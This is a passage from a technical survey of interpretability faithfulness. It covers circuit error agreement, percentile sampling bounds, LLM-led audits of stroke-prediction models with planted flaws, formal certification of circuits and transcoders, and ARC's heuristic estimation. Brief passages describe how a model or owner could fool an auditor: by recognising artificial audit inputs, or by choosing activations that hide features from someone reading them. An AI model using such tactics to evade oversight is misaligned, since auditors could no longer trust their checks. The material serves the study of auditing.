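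With 59 draws, for example, the auditor can use the largest value. It is too low only if all 59 draws fall below the true percentile, and the chance of that is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A tighter limit takes more draws, as these figures from uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso show:

| Percentile to limit | Percentile of the sample used as the limit | Confidence | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95th | 99th | 95% | 59 |
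| 95th | 96th | 95% | 1,282 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 95% | 1,049 |
| 99th | 99.5th | 99% | 1,736 |
| 99.9th | 99.95th | 99.9% | 31,236 |

Sampling cannot put an upper bound on the maximum in this way, however many draws the auditor takes. About one draw in twenty exceeds the 95th percentile, so the auditor can calculate how many draws it takes to get past it. But the worst input can be arbitrarily rare. If it comes up once in ten million inputs, 31,236 draws will miss it 99.7% of the time, and the sample places no limit on how large the disagreement there could be. Ruling out a large value requires a proof about the network and the surrogate. The "largest found" values in the previous table are therefore only lower bounds on the true maximum.

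The draws also have to be independent. The million pairs in the harsher test were not, because each input appeared in 1,000 of them, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso cautiously count them as 1,000 draws. With that many, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 93% confidence. But 1,000 draws are too few to bound the 99.9th percentile, since even the largest of them exceeds it only 63% of the time. In the milder test they drew a million pairs independently, so its percentiles are much more reliable.

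A percentile also depends on which inputs can be sampled. The names task has only eight objects. The researchers wonder what would happen if Mary had secret plans to give away an atomic bomb, but they couldn't find out by sampling more inputs with the same eight objects.

### Splitting the inputs by their form

Someone who suspects that an explanation fails on certain inputs can test it on those inputs. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, made variants of four tasks by changing the wording, complexity or subject matter. They found a circuit for each variant and tested it on the others, making 136 pairwise comparisons across three language models. In 43 comparisons, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did.

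In one task, the model is given a list of objects in boxes and must output what a certain box contains. A circuit found using questions about the first box scored 0.93 on normalized faithfulness for those questions, but 0.27 for questions about the eighth box. Someone who tested it on an even mixture of the two would get a middling score and might wrongly conclude that the circuit was equally unfaithful on both.

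A good score on a mixture of tasks doesn't prove that the network uses one mechanism for all of them, either. Rai and colleagues also found a single circuit for a mixture of addition and box questions. This circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found for addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found for boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit mostly combined edges from these two circuits.

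They suggest grouping examples by which edges matter most for each one, then finding a circuit for every group. This helps when nobody knows in advance which variants matter, though they treat the groups as hypotheses, not proven mechanisms. Training a network to be sparse doesn't remove the need for groups. Wu and colleagues found that Gao and colleagues' sparse models still used different circuits for different sentence patterns.

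### Splitting by whether the network is right

For a safety claim, the most important split is usually between inputs the network gets right and those it gets wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) measures agreement separately on each. *Error agreement* is the share of the network's mistakes on which the surrogate gives the same wrong answer. The one-line loan rule has an error agreement of zero, because it declines the applicants in row 8, the only ones the network wrongly approves.

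GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 prompts. These are the results for four circuits, with average activity in place of everything outside the circuit:

| Circuit | Normalized faithfulness | Agreement when the network is right | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand, 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC, 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG, 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
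| Edge Pruning, about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning are automatic methods for finding circuits. Zhang and colleagues set all three to match the network's full output, including its mistakes, so the low agreement on those mistakes can't be a result of optimizing for correct answers.

To see how an average hides this, round the network's error rate to 0.9% and consider the circuit found by hand on 100,000 prompts:

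| | Prompts | Circuit disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Network is right | 99,100 | 0.5%, or 496 |
| Network is wrong | 900 | 84.8%, or 763 |
| All | 100,000 | 1.3%, or 1,259 |

The circuit's fidelity is 98.7%, but three-fifths of its disagreements with the network fall on the 0.9% of prompts where the network makes a mistake. A rule that always gave the right name would disagree with the network only on those 900 prompts, so it would have higher fidelity than the circuit while explaining none of the network's errors.

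Comparing error rates wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the circuit's rate of 0.6% is not far from the network's 0.9%. The circuit makes 496 mistakes that the network doesn't make and shares 137 with it. Since only about a fifth of the circuit's mistakes are shared, someone who studied when the circuit fails would learn little about when the network does.

### Close calls

Networks often make mistakes when two answers are nearly tied, and a small difference between circuit and network can then change which answer wins. This alone could explain disagreement on the network's mistakes. To control for it, Zhang and colleagues paired each mistake with a right answer that the network had preferred by about the same margin.

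On one set of science questions, differences in margin explained the whole gap in agreement between right answers and mistakes. A circuit with 2% of the edges of Llama 3.1 (8B) agreed with 80.0% of the model's right answers and 54.9% of its mistakes. Among right answers with margins matching those of the mistakes, agreement was only 46.7%, so the circuit was bad at reproducing the model's close calls in general.

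Close calls explained much less of the disagreement on the names task. The circuit found by hand agreed with the network on 94.9% of matched right answers and 14.8% of mistakes. For EAP-IG, the figures were 81.9% and 42.4%, so matching narrowed the gap from 57 points to 40. These circuits therefore leave out something that contributes specifically to the network's mistakes.

The rarity of mistakes can't be the only reason a circuit matches a model's mistakes less often than its right answers. Gemma 2 was wrong on 38% of the science questions used to find its circuit, yet on new questions a circuit with 1% of its edges agreed with 80.3% of the model's right answers and 54.4% of its mistakes.

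Giving mistakes more weight in the search improves agreement on them but reduces agreement on right answers. When Zhang and colleagues gave mistakes half of the weight in ACDC, agreement on mistakes in the names task rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, while agreement on right answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 900 mistakes, that means matching about 250 more mistakes but about 7,600 fewer right answers.

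### Restoring the missing heads

Zhang and colleagues got much better results by putting back parts of the network that the names circuit omits. They started from the circuit found by hand and searched for attention heads at particular word positions that would reproduce the network's mistakes without losing its right answers. They added 63 combinations of head and position, then tested the larger circuit on 26,000 new prompts. The network got 225 of these prompts wrong.

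| | Original circuit | With the restored heads |
|---|---|---|
| Error agreement | 14.2% | 75.1% |
| Agreement when the network is right | 99.3% | 98.9% |
| Disagreement rate | 1.40% | 1.28% |

The larger circuit matched 137 more of the model's mistakes but stopped matching 106 of its right answers. Agreement on errors rose fivefold, yet the overall disagreement rate hardly changed. On another 5,200 prompts, agreement on right answers fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the researchers had been willing to accept.

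Random additions to the circuit, similar in kind to the new heads, matched only 17–41% of the mistakes, which suggests that the improvement doesn't come just from including more of the network. Adding a constant push towards the wrong name to the original circuit, with the same loss of right answers, matched just 20%, so the new heads probably do more than push towards that name on every prompt.

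The restored heads also helped explain the mistakes. In one prompt, Courtney gives a bone to someone who should be Sara, but the network answers "Courtney". Some of the restored heads carry information about the object, which changes the signal that normally turns attention away from the giver's name, so later heads copy the wrong name. When the researchers replaced the object's information with that from the word "snack", 107 of the 137 newly matched mistakes became right answers. This fits the finding about kisses and necklaces, although there the circuit fails on prompts that the network gets right. Both results suggest that the object affects which name GPT-2 chooses, an effect that the original account of the circuit leaves out.

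Zhang and colleagues point out that high error agreement is not enough to establish that a circuit is faithful. They recommend reporting it for several circuit sizes, along with the number of mistakes it is based on. The gap between agreement on right answers and agreement on mistakes shouldn't be reported alone, because it can shrink when agreement on right answers falls. For a documentation circuit found by hand, a different ablation method cut the gap from 41 points to 8, mainly by reducing agreement on right answers from 77% to 47%.

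### Testing with planted flaws

Error agreement can be measured only on mistakes that someone has already found. Researchers can test whether an audit would find an unknown fault by planting one. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) did this with models that predict how patients will fare after a stroke.

They trained four kinds of model for each of two outcomes, using data from nearly 12,000 patients, and made three faulty copies of each of the eight models. One copy underestimated the risk for a subgroup of patients, another reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and the third had a sudden jump or drop in risk at an arbitrary cut-off. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which were faulty. It could only submit made-up patients and see the predictions. In each audit it wrote a surrogate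 formula and a list of problems.

Liu and Yang scored the surrogates by R², the share of the variation in the model's predictions that the surrogate reproduces. They measured predictions in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted risk. Most of the planted subgroup flaws and jumps changed the log-odds by 1, which turns a 50% risk into 27% or 73%.

| Kind of model | Mean R² of surrogates | Audits that found the flaw |
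|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 15 of 18 |
| Explainable boosting machine (a sum of readable curves) | 0.990 | 18 of 18 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 18 of 18 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 18 of 18 |

The surrogates' fit, measured by R², did not indicate whether the audit had found the flaws. GPT-6 Astra found every flaw in the neural networks, whose surrogates fitted worst, but missed one in logistic regression, whose surrogates fitted best. This doesn't show that a good fit makes flaws harder to find, because all three misses were of the same flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

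A surrogate can have a high R² and still miss a flaw in the model. Suppose the model's log-odds have a standard deviation of 1.5, and a flaw lowers them by 1 for 6% of patients. A surrogate that matches the model perfectly except for missing the flaw has a mean squared error of 0.06. The variance of the log-odds is 2.25, so the surrogate's R² is about 0.97, close to the average of 0.976 across all the audits.

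The best-performing auditor in the study was a script that searched directly for the three kinds of flaw, without writing a surrogate, and it found all 24 flaws. The script had an advantage over GPT-6 Astra, because the people who wrote it knew how Liu and Yang would plant the flaws and gave it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra didn't have the list, but its instructions named the three kinds of flaw. Nobody knows how well it would do with a kind it hadn't been told about.

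GPT-6 Astra also reported many problems that didn't matter. Of the 1,089 reports that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed a test they had fixed in advance, mostly because the effect was real but small. They couldn't find the reported effect in the model for 15% of the reports. GPT-6 Astra listed an average of 17 problems for clean models and 10 for faulty ones. But when it found the planted flaw, it almost always listed that flaw first. A program can check each report by querying the model again.

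In an earlier study of simulated patients, Liu and Yang (2026, *Computation, not weight access*) tested the same language model on neural networks whose contents they knew. With a tool for running calculations, it found a subgroup with under-recorded deaths in six of six audits, and it raised no false alarms in 21 audits of networks with no planted relationship. It did as well by querying the networks as by reading their weights.

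None of these flaws was designed to avoid detection. GPT-6 Astra invents the patients it submits, so an owner who can recognise invented patients could hide a flaw from it the way Slack and colleagues hid a classifier's use of race from LIME.

### Four kinds of disagreement

With these measurements, a builder can sort disagreements by how they arise and where they fall. Some are *scattered*, meaning they occur at about the same rate in every group anyone has checked. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, one documentation circuit agreed with the network on 66.3% of the network's right answers and 66.3% of its mistakes. The circuit is poor, but a single figure fairly describes its agreement on both groups. Scattered disagreement does the least harm to estimates of averages, and the builder can reduce it by allowing a more complex surrogate.

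*Concentrated* disagreement falls mainly on one group. The names circuit disagrees with the network on 1,259 of 100,000 prompts, and 763 of those are among the network's 900 mistakes, where an even spread would put about 11. The builder should report a separate rate for such a group, add what the surrogate is missing, or state that the explanation doesn't cover it. The builder also needs to check the groups on new inputs, because anyone who tries enough groups will find one that looks bad by chance.

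Disagreement is *one-directional* if the surrogate nearly always errs on the same side, as the income rule does. A builder should count the two directions separately, since disagreements on the unsafe side undermine a safety claim. The names circuit is right where the network is wrong on 763 prompts, and wrong where the network is right on 496, so neither can be used as a cautious version of the other.

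Deliberately induced disagreement differs from other kinds because someone chooses the inputs on which it occurs. If the model can distinguish the auditor's inputs from those in real use, the auditor can't infer the rate of disagreement in real use from the rate in the test. Adding more test inputs doesn't help, since they would look just as artificial. The auditor needs inputs recorded from real use, submitted in a way that the model's owner can't distinguish from ordinary traffic.

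## Proving a bound on the disagreement

Unlike a test on recorded inputs, a proof covers every input in a stated set, including those nobody has recorded. The simplest proof checks each input. For example, checking all eight rows of the loan table proves that the income rule disagrees with the network on exactly one of them. If the lender collected 60 yes/no facts about each applicant, the table would have more than 10¹⁸ rows, so a proof would have to deal with many rows at once, which requires knowing something about how the network works.

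Bastani and colleagues proved that their repaired Pong tree never loses, but the proof didn't apply to the network that the tree imitated. Other researchers have tried to prove things about the network itself, or about how far an explanation can differ from it.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny transformer to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. It has one attention head, no feedforward layers and 8,320 weights, and there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. They trained 151 versions from different random starting points, which were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

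"Output the largest number" is a one-line program that imitates the network, so the network's accuracy is also the program's fidelity. If someone proves that the network is at least 95% accurate when all inputs are equally common, the program disagrees with it on at most 5% of inputs.

Gross and colleagues first worked out how the network does the task. The head gives about 3.4 times as much attention to each number as to the number one below it, so 50 gets about 12 times as much as 48. It then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers and a direct route from the last number to the output hardly matter.

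This description reduces the number of cases to check. The head's output is a weighted average of what it copies from each position, so a mixture of smaller numbers can't push the output further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. For example, the network must be right on the list 50, 7, 31, 12 if it is right on every list that has the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number from the original, such as 50, 7, 7, 12 and 50, 31, 31, 12. Checking lists with at most three different numbers is therefore enough. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the number of cases grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

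Gross and colleagues use sub-cubic proofs that involve only two numbers at a time and assume the worst about everything else. They call this "pessimal ablation" because it replaces the unexplained parts of the network with whatever would do the most damage.

| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved | Limit on the disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.92% | 0.08% |
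| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 4.7% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% | 29.8% |

The networks are the same in every row, so the figures are lower only because the shorter proofs leave things out. Moving from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the work about four-million-fold and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the work only 16-fold and lowers the guarantee by 25 points. Further simplifications lowered the guarantee to 28.3% and hardly reduced the work. The cubic proof cannot rule out that the network is wrong on about 790,000 lists, though it is actually wrong on about 13,000.

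Brute force is still the best choice on a task this small if enough compute is available. But each extra number in the list multiplies the brute-force work by more than 64, while the work for the cubic proof grows only with the square of the list's length.

The shorter proofs guarantee lower accuracy because they take the worst case for each part of the network separately. Suppose two parts each contribute to the right answer's lead over the others. When the last number is even, the first part adds 5 and the second subtracts 4. When it is odd, the first subtracts 5 and the second adds 6. The lead is always 1, so the network is always right. But the separate worst cases add up to −5 − 4 = −9, which is too low to prove the network right, even though the two cases never occur together. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the predictable share of one part's contribution into the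 other part before taking worst cases. Without this step, the sub-cubic proof guarantees only 34.9% accuracy.

The guarantee also gives some indication of how good the explanation is. Some sub-cubic proofs treat the attention scores as depending only on the size of the number attended to. Proofs of the same length gave better guarantees for networks where this was closer to the truth, although how close it was accounted for at most 41% of the variation in the guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising kind of explanation because they take account of many explanatory virtues at once.

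### Why small errors add up

An explanation that is nearly right can still give a useless proof. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied, a product of several matrices determines the attention scores. When they approximated each matrix separately, the errors were small, and so was the actual error in the product. But the worst-case error from combining them was orders of magnitude larger, so the resulting guarantee was trivial.

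As a rough example, suppose that multiplying two matrices adds up 32 errors, each of them +1 or −1. If the signs are unrelated, the total is usually around √32, or 5.7. If they all match, it is 32. Someone who can't rule out matching signs has to allow for 32, which is about 5.7 times the typical total. After three such steps, the bound is about 180 times the typical error. Multiplying out the matrices would give the real error, but the approximation was meant to avoid that work.

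Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short, readable reason why the errors in a network cancel. If so, a better explanation wouldn't help. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens.

### Certifying a circuit

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a circuit's outputs can differ from the whole network's. They use a verifier, a program that takes a network, a set of inputs and a description of forbidden outputs, and tries to prove that no input in the set produces a forbidden output. Verifiers normally examine one network at a time. Hadad and colleagues therefore join the circuit and the full network to the same input, which makes one larger network with two sets of outputs. They then forbid any pair of outputs that differ by more than a tolerance δ. If the verifier succeeds,

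‖g(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in the set Z,

where f is the network and g is the circuit. This limits worst-case disagreement over Z, which consists of all the images within a small distance of some chosen ones.

If a network computes 2·max(x, 0) + 0.1·max(−x, 0) and a circuit keeps only the first term, the two match exactly on any sample of positive numbers. Over all x from −1 to 1, the largest difference is 0.1, at x = −1. A verifier could therefore certify the circuit for a tolerance of 0.1 but not for 0.05.

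The result also depends on what replaces the components outside the circuit, as Miller and colleagues found. A separate guarantee therefore requires the circuit's output on each chosen image to stay within δ of the network's, whatever values the ablated components take, as long as the network could produce those values on some image in the set. To check this, Hadad and colleagues give the joined network two inputs. The circuit receives the chosen image, while the full network receives a second image, which can be any in the set, and supplies the ablated values.

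They search for a circuit by starting with the whole network and trying to remove one component at a time. A component stays out if the verifier can still prove the tolerance. They compared this with the same search using sampled inputs in place of the verifier, and produced 100 circuits each way for each dataset:

| Images | Components, sampled search | Sampled circuits within tolerance on all of Z | Components, certified search | Time per certified circuit |
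|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Views from a taxiing aircraft (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

Every certified circuit stays within tolerance by construction. The sampled search took less than half a second, but most of its circuits exceeded the tolerance on some input close to the images used to find them. Certification takes a lot of computing time, but the certified circuits needed only 2–26% more components. Similarly, in the ablation test, only 33–63% of the circuits found by ablating with zeros or averages stayed within tolerance for every permitted replacement.

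Exceeding the tolerance doesn't necessarily change the circuit's answer, because the tolerance applies to scores. A more serious limitation is that Z contains only slight alterations of particular images. A certificate for one photograph of a stop sign doesn't cover a photograph of the same sign in the rain. The method also can't yet handle the largest networks, because the verifiers can't.

Removing one component at a time can leave unnecessary parts in the circuit. Suppose three components output b, a and a, and the network outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. The two copies of a cancel, so the output is always b. Removing just one copy changes the output, so the search keeps all three components, even though the first alone would be enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this can't happen if three conditions hold: they require both guarantees together, the ablation values come from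 a set of inputs that includes Z, and any mixture of possible activations also counts as possible. Adding a component then never breaks a guarantee, and the search ends with a circuit from which no group of components can be removed without breaking one.

### Certifying the replacement layers of a language model

Researchers often derive explanations of language models from replacement layers. The error term that corrects such a layer can be small on one prompt and large on another. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove bounds on its size that hold for a whole set of activations.

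They chose sentences from Wikipedia and picked one word in each. They paraphrased the text before that word by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word, or having a language model rephrase it. For each paraphrase, they recorded the activations at the chosen word in a given layer. The lowest and highest values of each activation define a box. The box contains the activations from every paraphrase, but also vast numbers of other combinations of values that may not correspond to any sentence.

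Ladner and Althoff first searched each box for the point that changed the most features. They tested transcoders and sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a small number of active features. They measured the overlap between two lists of features with the Jaccard index, which is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. For two lists of 20, an index of 0.27 means that about 9 features are the same.

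Across nine combinations of model and replacement, the boxes for one synonym left roughly 9 to 16 of the top 20 features unchanged in the worst-affected layer. With full rephrasing, only about 2 to 11 remained. GPT-2's autoencoder did worst in both cases. Full rephrasing changed about half the features or more in eight of the nine combinations.

In one example, a sentence asks how someone could "culture a sample" with laboratory equipment, and four of the top eight features for "culture" concern biology. Ladner and Althoff used a box that included the same sentence with "somebody" in place of "someone", and found a point at which all four biological features dropped out of the top eight. They present this as a way to fool an auditor who reads the features. But they were searching for a point that suppressed those four features, and it could be anywhere in the box, so the result doesn't show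 that writing "somebody" would fool anyone.

To limit the error term, they ask a verifier to prove that

|MLP(h) − TC(h)| ≤ δ in every coordinate, for every h in the box,

where MLP is the feedforward layer and TC is its transcoder. The verifier works with ranges instead of single values. If an activation lies between 1 and 2 and its weight is 3, for example, it contributes between 3 and 6 to the next sum. These ranges can be too wide, so the smallest δ that the verifier can prove may be larger than the true maximum. A search for bad points gives a lower limit, and the true maximum lies between the two.

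In layer 1 of GPT-2, the certified limit for the autoencoder was below 1, about as much as the model's own activations changed within the box. Both limits rose in later layers, so loose ranges alone don't explain the growing gap. The other models showed the same trend. Ladner and Althoff conclude that the replacements in GPT-2's later layers may be too inaccurate for meaningful interpretation.

They then retrained the layer-6 autoencoder with a penalty for large errors anywhere in a box. This reduced the certified limit by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. But the typical limit was still about 50, and it was above 870 for a quarter of the test sentences. The retrained autoencoder also did slightly worse on ordinary sentences. In a further test where every activation could vary by only 0.01, retraining raised the typical limit from 11 to 30. When each could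 vary by 0.1, it lowered the limit from 320 to 95. Retraining therefore helps when the activations can vary widely, but it loses some accuracy close to the original sentence.

Even after retraining, Ladner and Althoff could prove for only two or three of the top 20 features that they stay in the top 20 throughout the box. The replacement may still be a good explanation, because a faithful replacement should show different features when a paraphrase changes what the network does. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the paraphrases that swapped in a single synonym, and they attribute the low number of provably stable features mainly to the network's own fragility. This is plausible but hard to confirm, since the prediction stayed the same for the other 79%, and the true number of stable features may be higher than the number they can prove. Stability alone also doesn't make an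 explanation good, since a replacement with the same features active on every input would keep all 20 and explain nothing.

Each of these guarantees covers only one layer. A guarantee for the whole model would need ranges that hold from the first layer to the last, and those ranges quickly become too wide to be useful. Gross and colleagues encountered the same compounding of errors two years earlier. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block of the model separately and checking that all its possible outputs lie inside the box assumed for the next block's inputs. Their boxes aren't large enough yet, and the one for layer 6 of GPT-2 would have to be about five times wider.

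### Extracting an exact program with a proof

If a small network is designed for the purpose, it is possible to prove that its explanation never disagrees with it. In *Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse*, Hara and Watanabe (2026) trained networks on relations in family trees and in graphs (sets of points joined by arrows). Typical tasks were to tell whether a person has a father and whether one point can be reached from another in at most six steps. Each network has up to 12 hidden units and can use networks that have already learned simpler relations.

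The proof has two parts. One shows that a logical formula gives the same answer as the network on every permitted input. The other shows that this formula is equivalent to the rule the network was supposed to learn.

In the network for "has a father", for example, the output always lies between −8.4355 and −8.4354 for a person without a father and between 15.3924 and 15.3925 for a person with one. The network's answer is "yes" when the output is zero or more, so its formula is "there is someone who is this person's father". These ranges hold for family trees of any size, because the network combines information about other people only through operations such as checking whether anyone has a property and counting up to a fixed limit. This leaves finitely many cases, and the extraction program calculates a range of outputs for each.

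Hara and Watanabe made ten attempts at each of 14 tasks. They proved the network correct in 74 of 100 attempts at the main tasks and 22 of 40 at the supporting ones. 108 networks made no errors on validation or test data, but the proof succeeded for only 96 of them. Two of the other 12 were supposed to recognise points with exactly one or exactly two outgoing arrows, but they also wrongly required some point in the graph not to be red. Both networks therefore fail when every point is red, though no test graph exposed this. A third network was correct, but the checker couldn't prove it.

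In 26 of the 44 attempts that they count as failures, the program found a formula that matches the network everywhere but couldn't determine whether the formula was equivalent to the intended rule. That could be enough for someone who only wants to explain the network, if the formula is readable. The formula for "next to a red point" was 355,428 characters long before simplification reduced it to a short rule.

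A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to check. In a separate experiment, Hara and Watanabe checked some networks only for general properties of the right answer, such as symmetry, and not against the full rule. A rule that always gives the same answer would have passed this check. All 20 networks trained with feedback from the check eventually passed it, but 12 had learned the wrong rule.

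The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Rounding is unlikely to matter when the outputs are as far from zero as in the father example, though it could change the answer when an output is close to the cut-off.

These four kinds of proof cover quite different things:

| Work | Size of network | Inputs covered | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross and colleagues | 8,320 weights | All 16.8 million lists of four numbers | The network is right on at least a certain share |
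| Hadad and colleagues | Small image classifiers | All images within a small distance of chosen ones | The circuit's scores stay within δ of the network's |
| Ladner and Althoff | One layer at a time, in models with 0.1–2.6 billion weights | All activations in a box around one sentence's paraphrases | The replacement's output stays within δ of the layer's |
| Hara and Watanabe | Up to 12 hidden units, plus any networks it reuses | All finite family trees or graphs that meet stated conditions | The network and the formula always give the same answer |

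The only proofs about the internals of a language model cover one layer, for inputs close to one sentence. A lender, or anyone else with a large network, can't currently prove that a readable explanation matches the network on every input.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the work of Gross and colleagues, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) argues that the standard of proof is too strict. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including interactions that have nothing to do with the behaviour in question. Proving that such interactions don't matter can be extremely hard. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, although there is no known reason to expect anything else.

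ARC's alternative is a *heuristic explanation*, which assumes that the parts of a network are unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. For π, this gives an estimate of one tenth, which can be revised if someone finds a pattern in the digits. ARC applied this approach to the largest-of-four network by following roughly the same steps as the cubic proof, but estimating the errors instead of assuming the worst. The resulting estimates were much closer to the network's true accuracy than the bounds from any of the short proofs.

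ARC judges these explanations by their total surprise, measured in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

Consider a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight yes/no inputs and always outputs "true". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs carries one bit of surprise, for a total of 256 bits. Explaining that the last gate is an OR takes one bit. An OR gate outputs "true" three quarters of the time on random inputs, which leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or 106.25 bits of surprise, for a total of 107.25. Explaining that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other takes 23 bits in all and leaves no surprise, since either a statement or its opposite must be true. Only this last explanation is a proof, but the one about the OR gate still removes more than half of the surprise.

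More recently, ARC has aimed to beat random sampling. *Competing with sampling* sets a minimum standard. In the time it takes to run a network on N random inputs, a method that reasons from the network's structure should estimate its average output at least as accurately as those N runs would. This would help most with rare events. Suppose a catastrophe requires three things to happen at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the three are independent, the catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to measure that directly, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

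This approach can underestimate the probability because the three things may not be independent. If they have an unnoticed common cause, they could always happen together, and the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A worst-case proof would allow for this, but a heuristic explanation doesn't until someone points out the common cause. Anyone who bases a safety claim on such an estimate therefore also needs evidence that the search for connections was thorough.

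So far, the method works best on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies it to simple feedforward networks with random weights. The method starts with the mean and variance of the inputs and estimates how each layer changes them, along with further statistics about how the activations vary together, without ever running the network. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the calculations, according to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, although it was often slower in practice because the code wasn't optimised for the hardware. It did even better on rare events. With about as many calculations as it takes to sample N inputs, it sometimes came within 30% of the true probability for events a hundred times rarer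 than one in N.

Training makes the problem much harder, because it can create complicated relationships between activations that these statistics leave out. ARC hopes to record such relationships during training and pass them to the estimation method. For now, its target is only to match random sampling on a network with 432 weights from *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of small trained networks, and ARC says even that would be a major breakthrough. The method also needs an exact mathematical description of how often each input occurs, which is available for random numbers and board games but not for the requests people send to a chatbot.

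## Setting the disagreement a safety claim can bear

A developer who can't prove a bound for a chatbot has to test it, and needs to know how much disagreement the explanation can have and still support the safety claim. That depends on the claim. Call an output unsafe if it breaks the claim, for example by helping a user make a weapon. For any network f and surrogate g,

P(f unsafe) ≤ P(g unsafe) + P(unsafe-side disagreement).

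To see why, take any input on which the network's output is unsafe. The surrogate's output on that input is either unsafe too, which counts toward the first term, or safe, which makes it an unsafe-side disagreement and counts toward the second. Suppose a developer compares the two on a million requests:

| Surrogate's answer | Network's answer | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | The same safe answer | 954,000 |
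| Safe | A different safe answer | 30,000 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 5,000 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 10,000 |
| Unsafe | The same unsafe answer | 1,000 |

The disagreement rate is 4.5%, but most of the disagreements don't affect the safety claim. The 30,000 harmless ones appear in neither term of the bound, so there could be ten times as many without changing it. The 5,000 over-cautious ones, where only the surrogate is unsafe, can't hide an unsafe output of the network, but they loosen the bound by raising the surrogate's unsafe rate. The formula gives 6,000 + 10,000 = 16,000 unsafe outputs, which exceeds the network's actual 11,000 by exactly those 5,000 disagreements.

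If the claim is that at most a share t of the network's outputs are unsafe, the unsafe-side disagreement (the share of inputs where the network is unsafe but the surrogate g is safe) can be at most t − P(g unsafe). If the surrogate is never unsafe, this disagreement can be as high as t. But if such a surrogate has 1% unsafe-side disagreement, it supports only a 1% bound, which allows up to 10,000 harmful answers per million, 10,000 times too many for a claim of one in a million.

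### How many tests a small rate needs

If n independent tests find no unsafe-side disagreements, the true rate may still be above zero, but it is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance that all n tests pass is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The 59 draws that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso need to limit a 95th percentile come from the same calculation, since 3/59 is about 5%.

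| Highest rate the claim allows | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

When the margin is thin, whether a system meets its target can depend on the statistical method. *Modular optical fault-tolerant quantum computation* (2026) reports no failures in 200,000 samples of an error-correction scheme for quantum computers. The exact version of the rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.5 failures in 100,000, which misses the paper's target of 1 in 100,000. A Bayesian method gives 0.96 in 100,000, which would meet the target. The paper applies the stricter method and keeps the samples used to explore the design separate from those used to certify it. Developers of AI systems would do well to do both, because anyone who can choose the method or the sample after seeing the results can usually find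 a combination that passes.

A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n. After one failure in three million tests, the developer can claim only 1.6 in a million. (Extending the test until it passes requires a stricter calculation, because it gives the network extra chances.)

To have a good chance of passing, the network also has to be much safer than claimed. If its true failure rate is exactly one in a million, it has only a 5% chance of getting through three million tests without a failure. At one in ten million, it has a 74% chance.

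### When the inputs change

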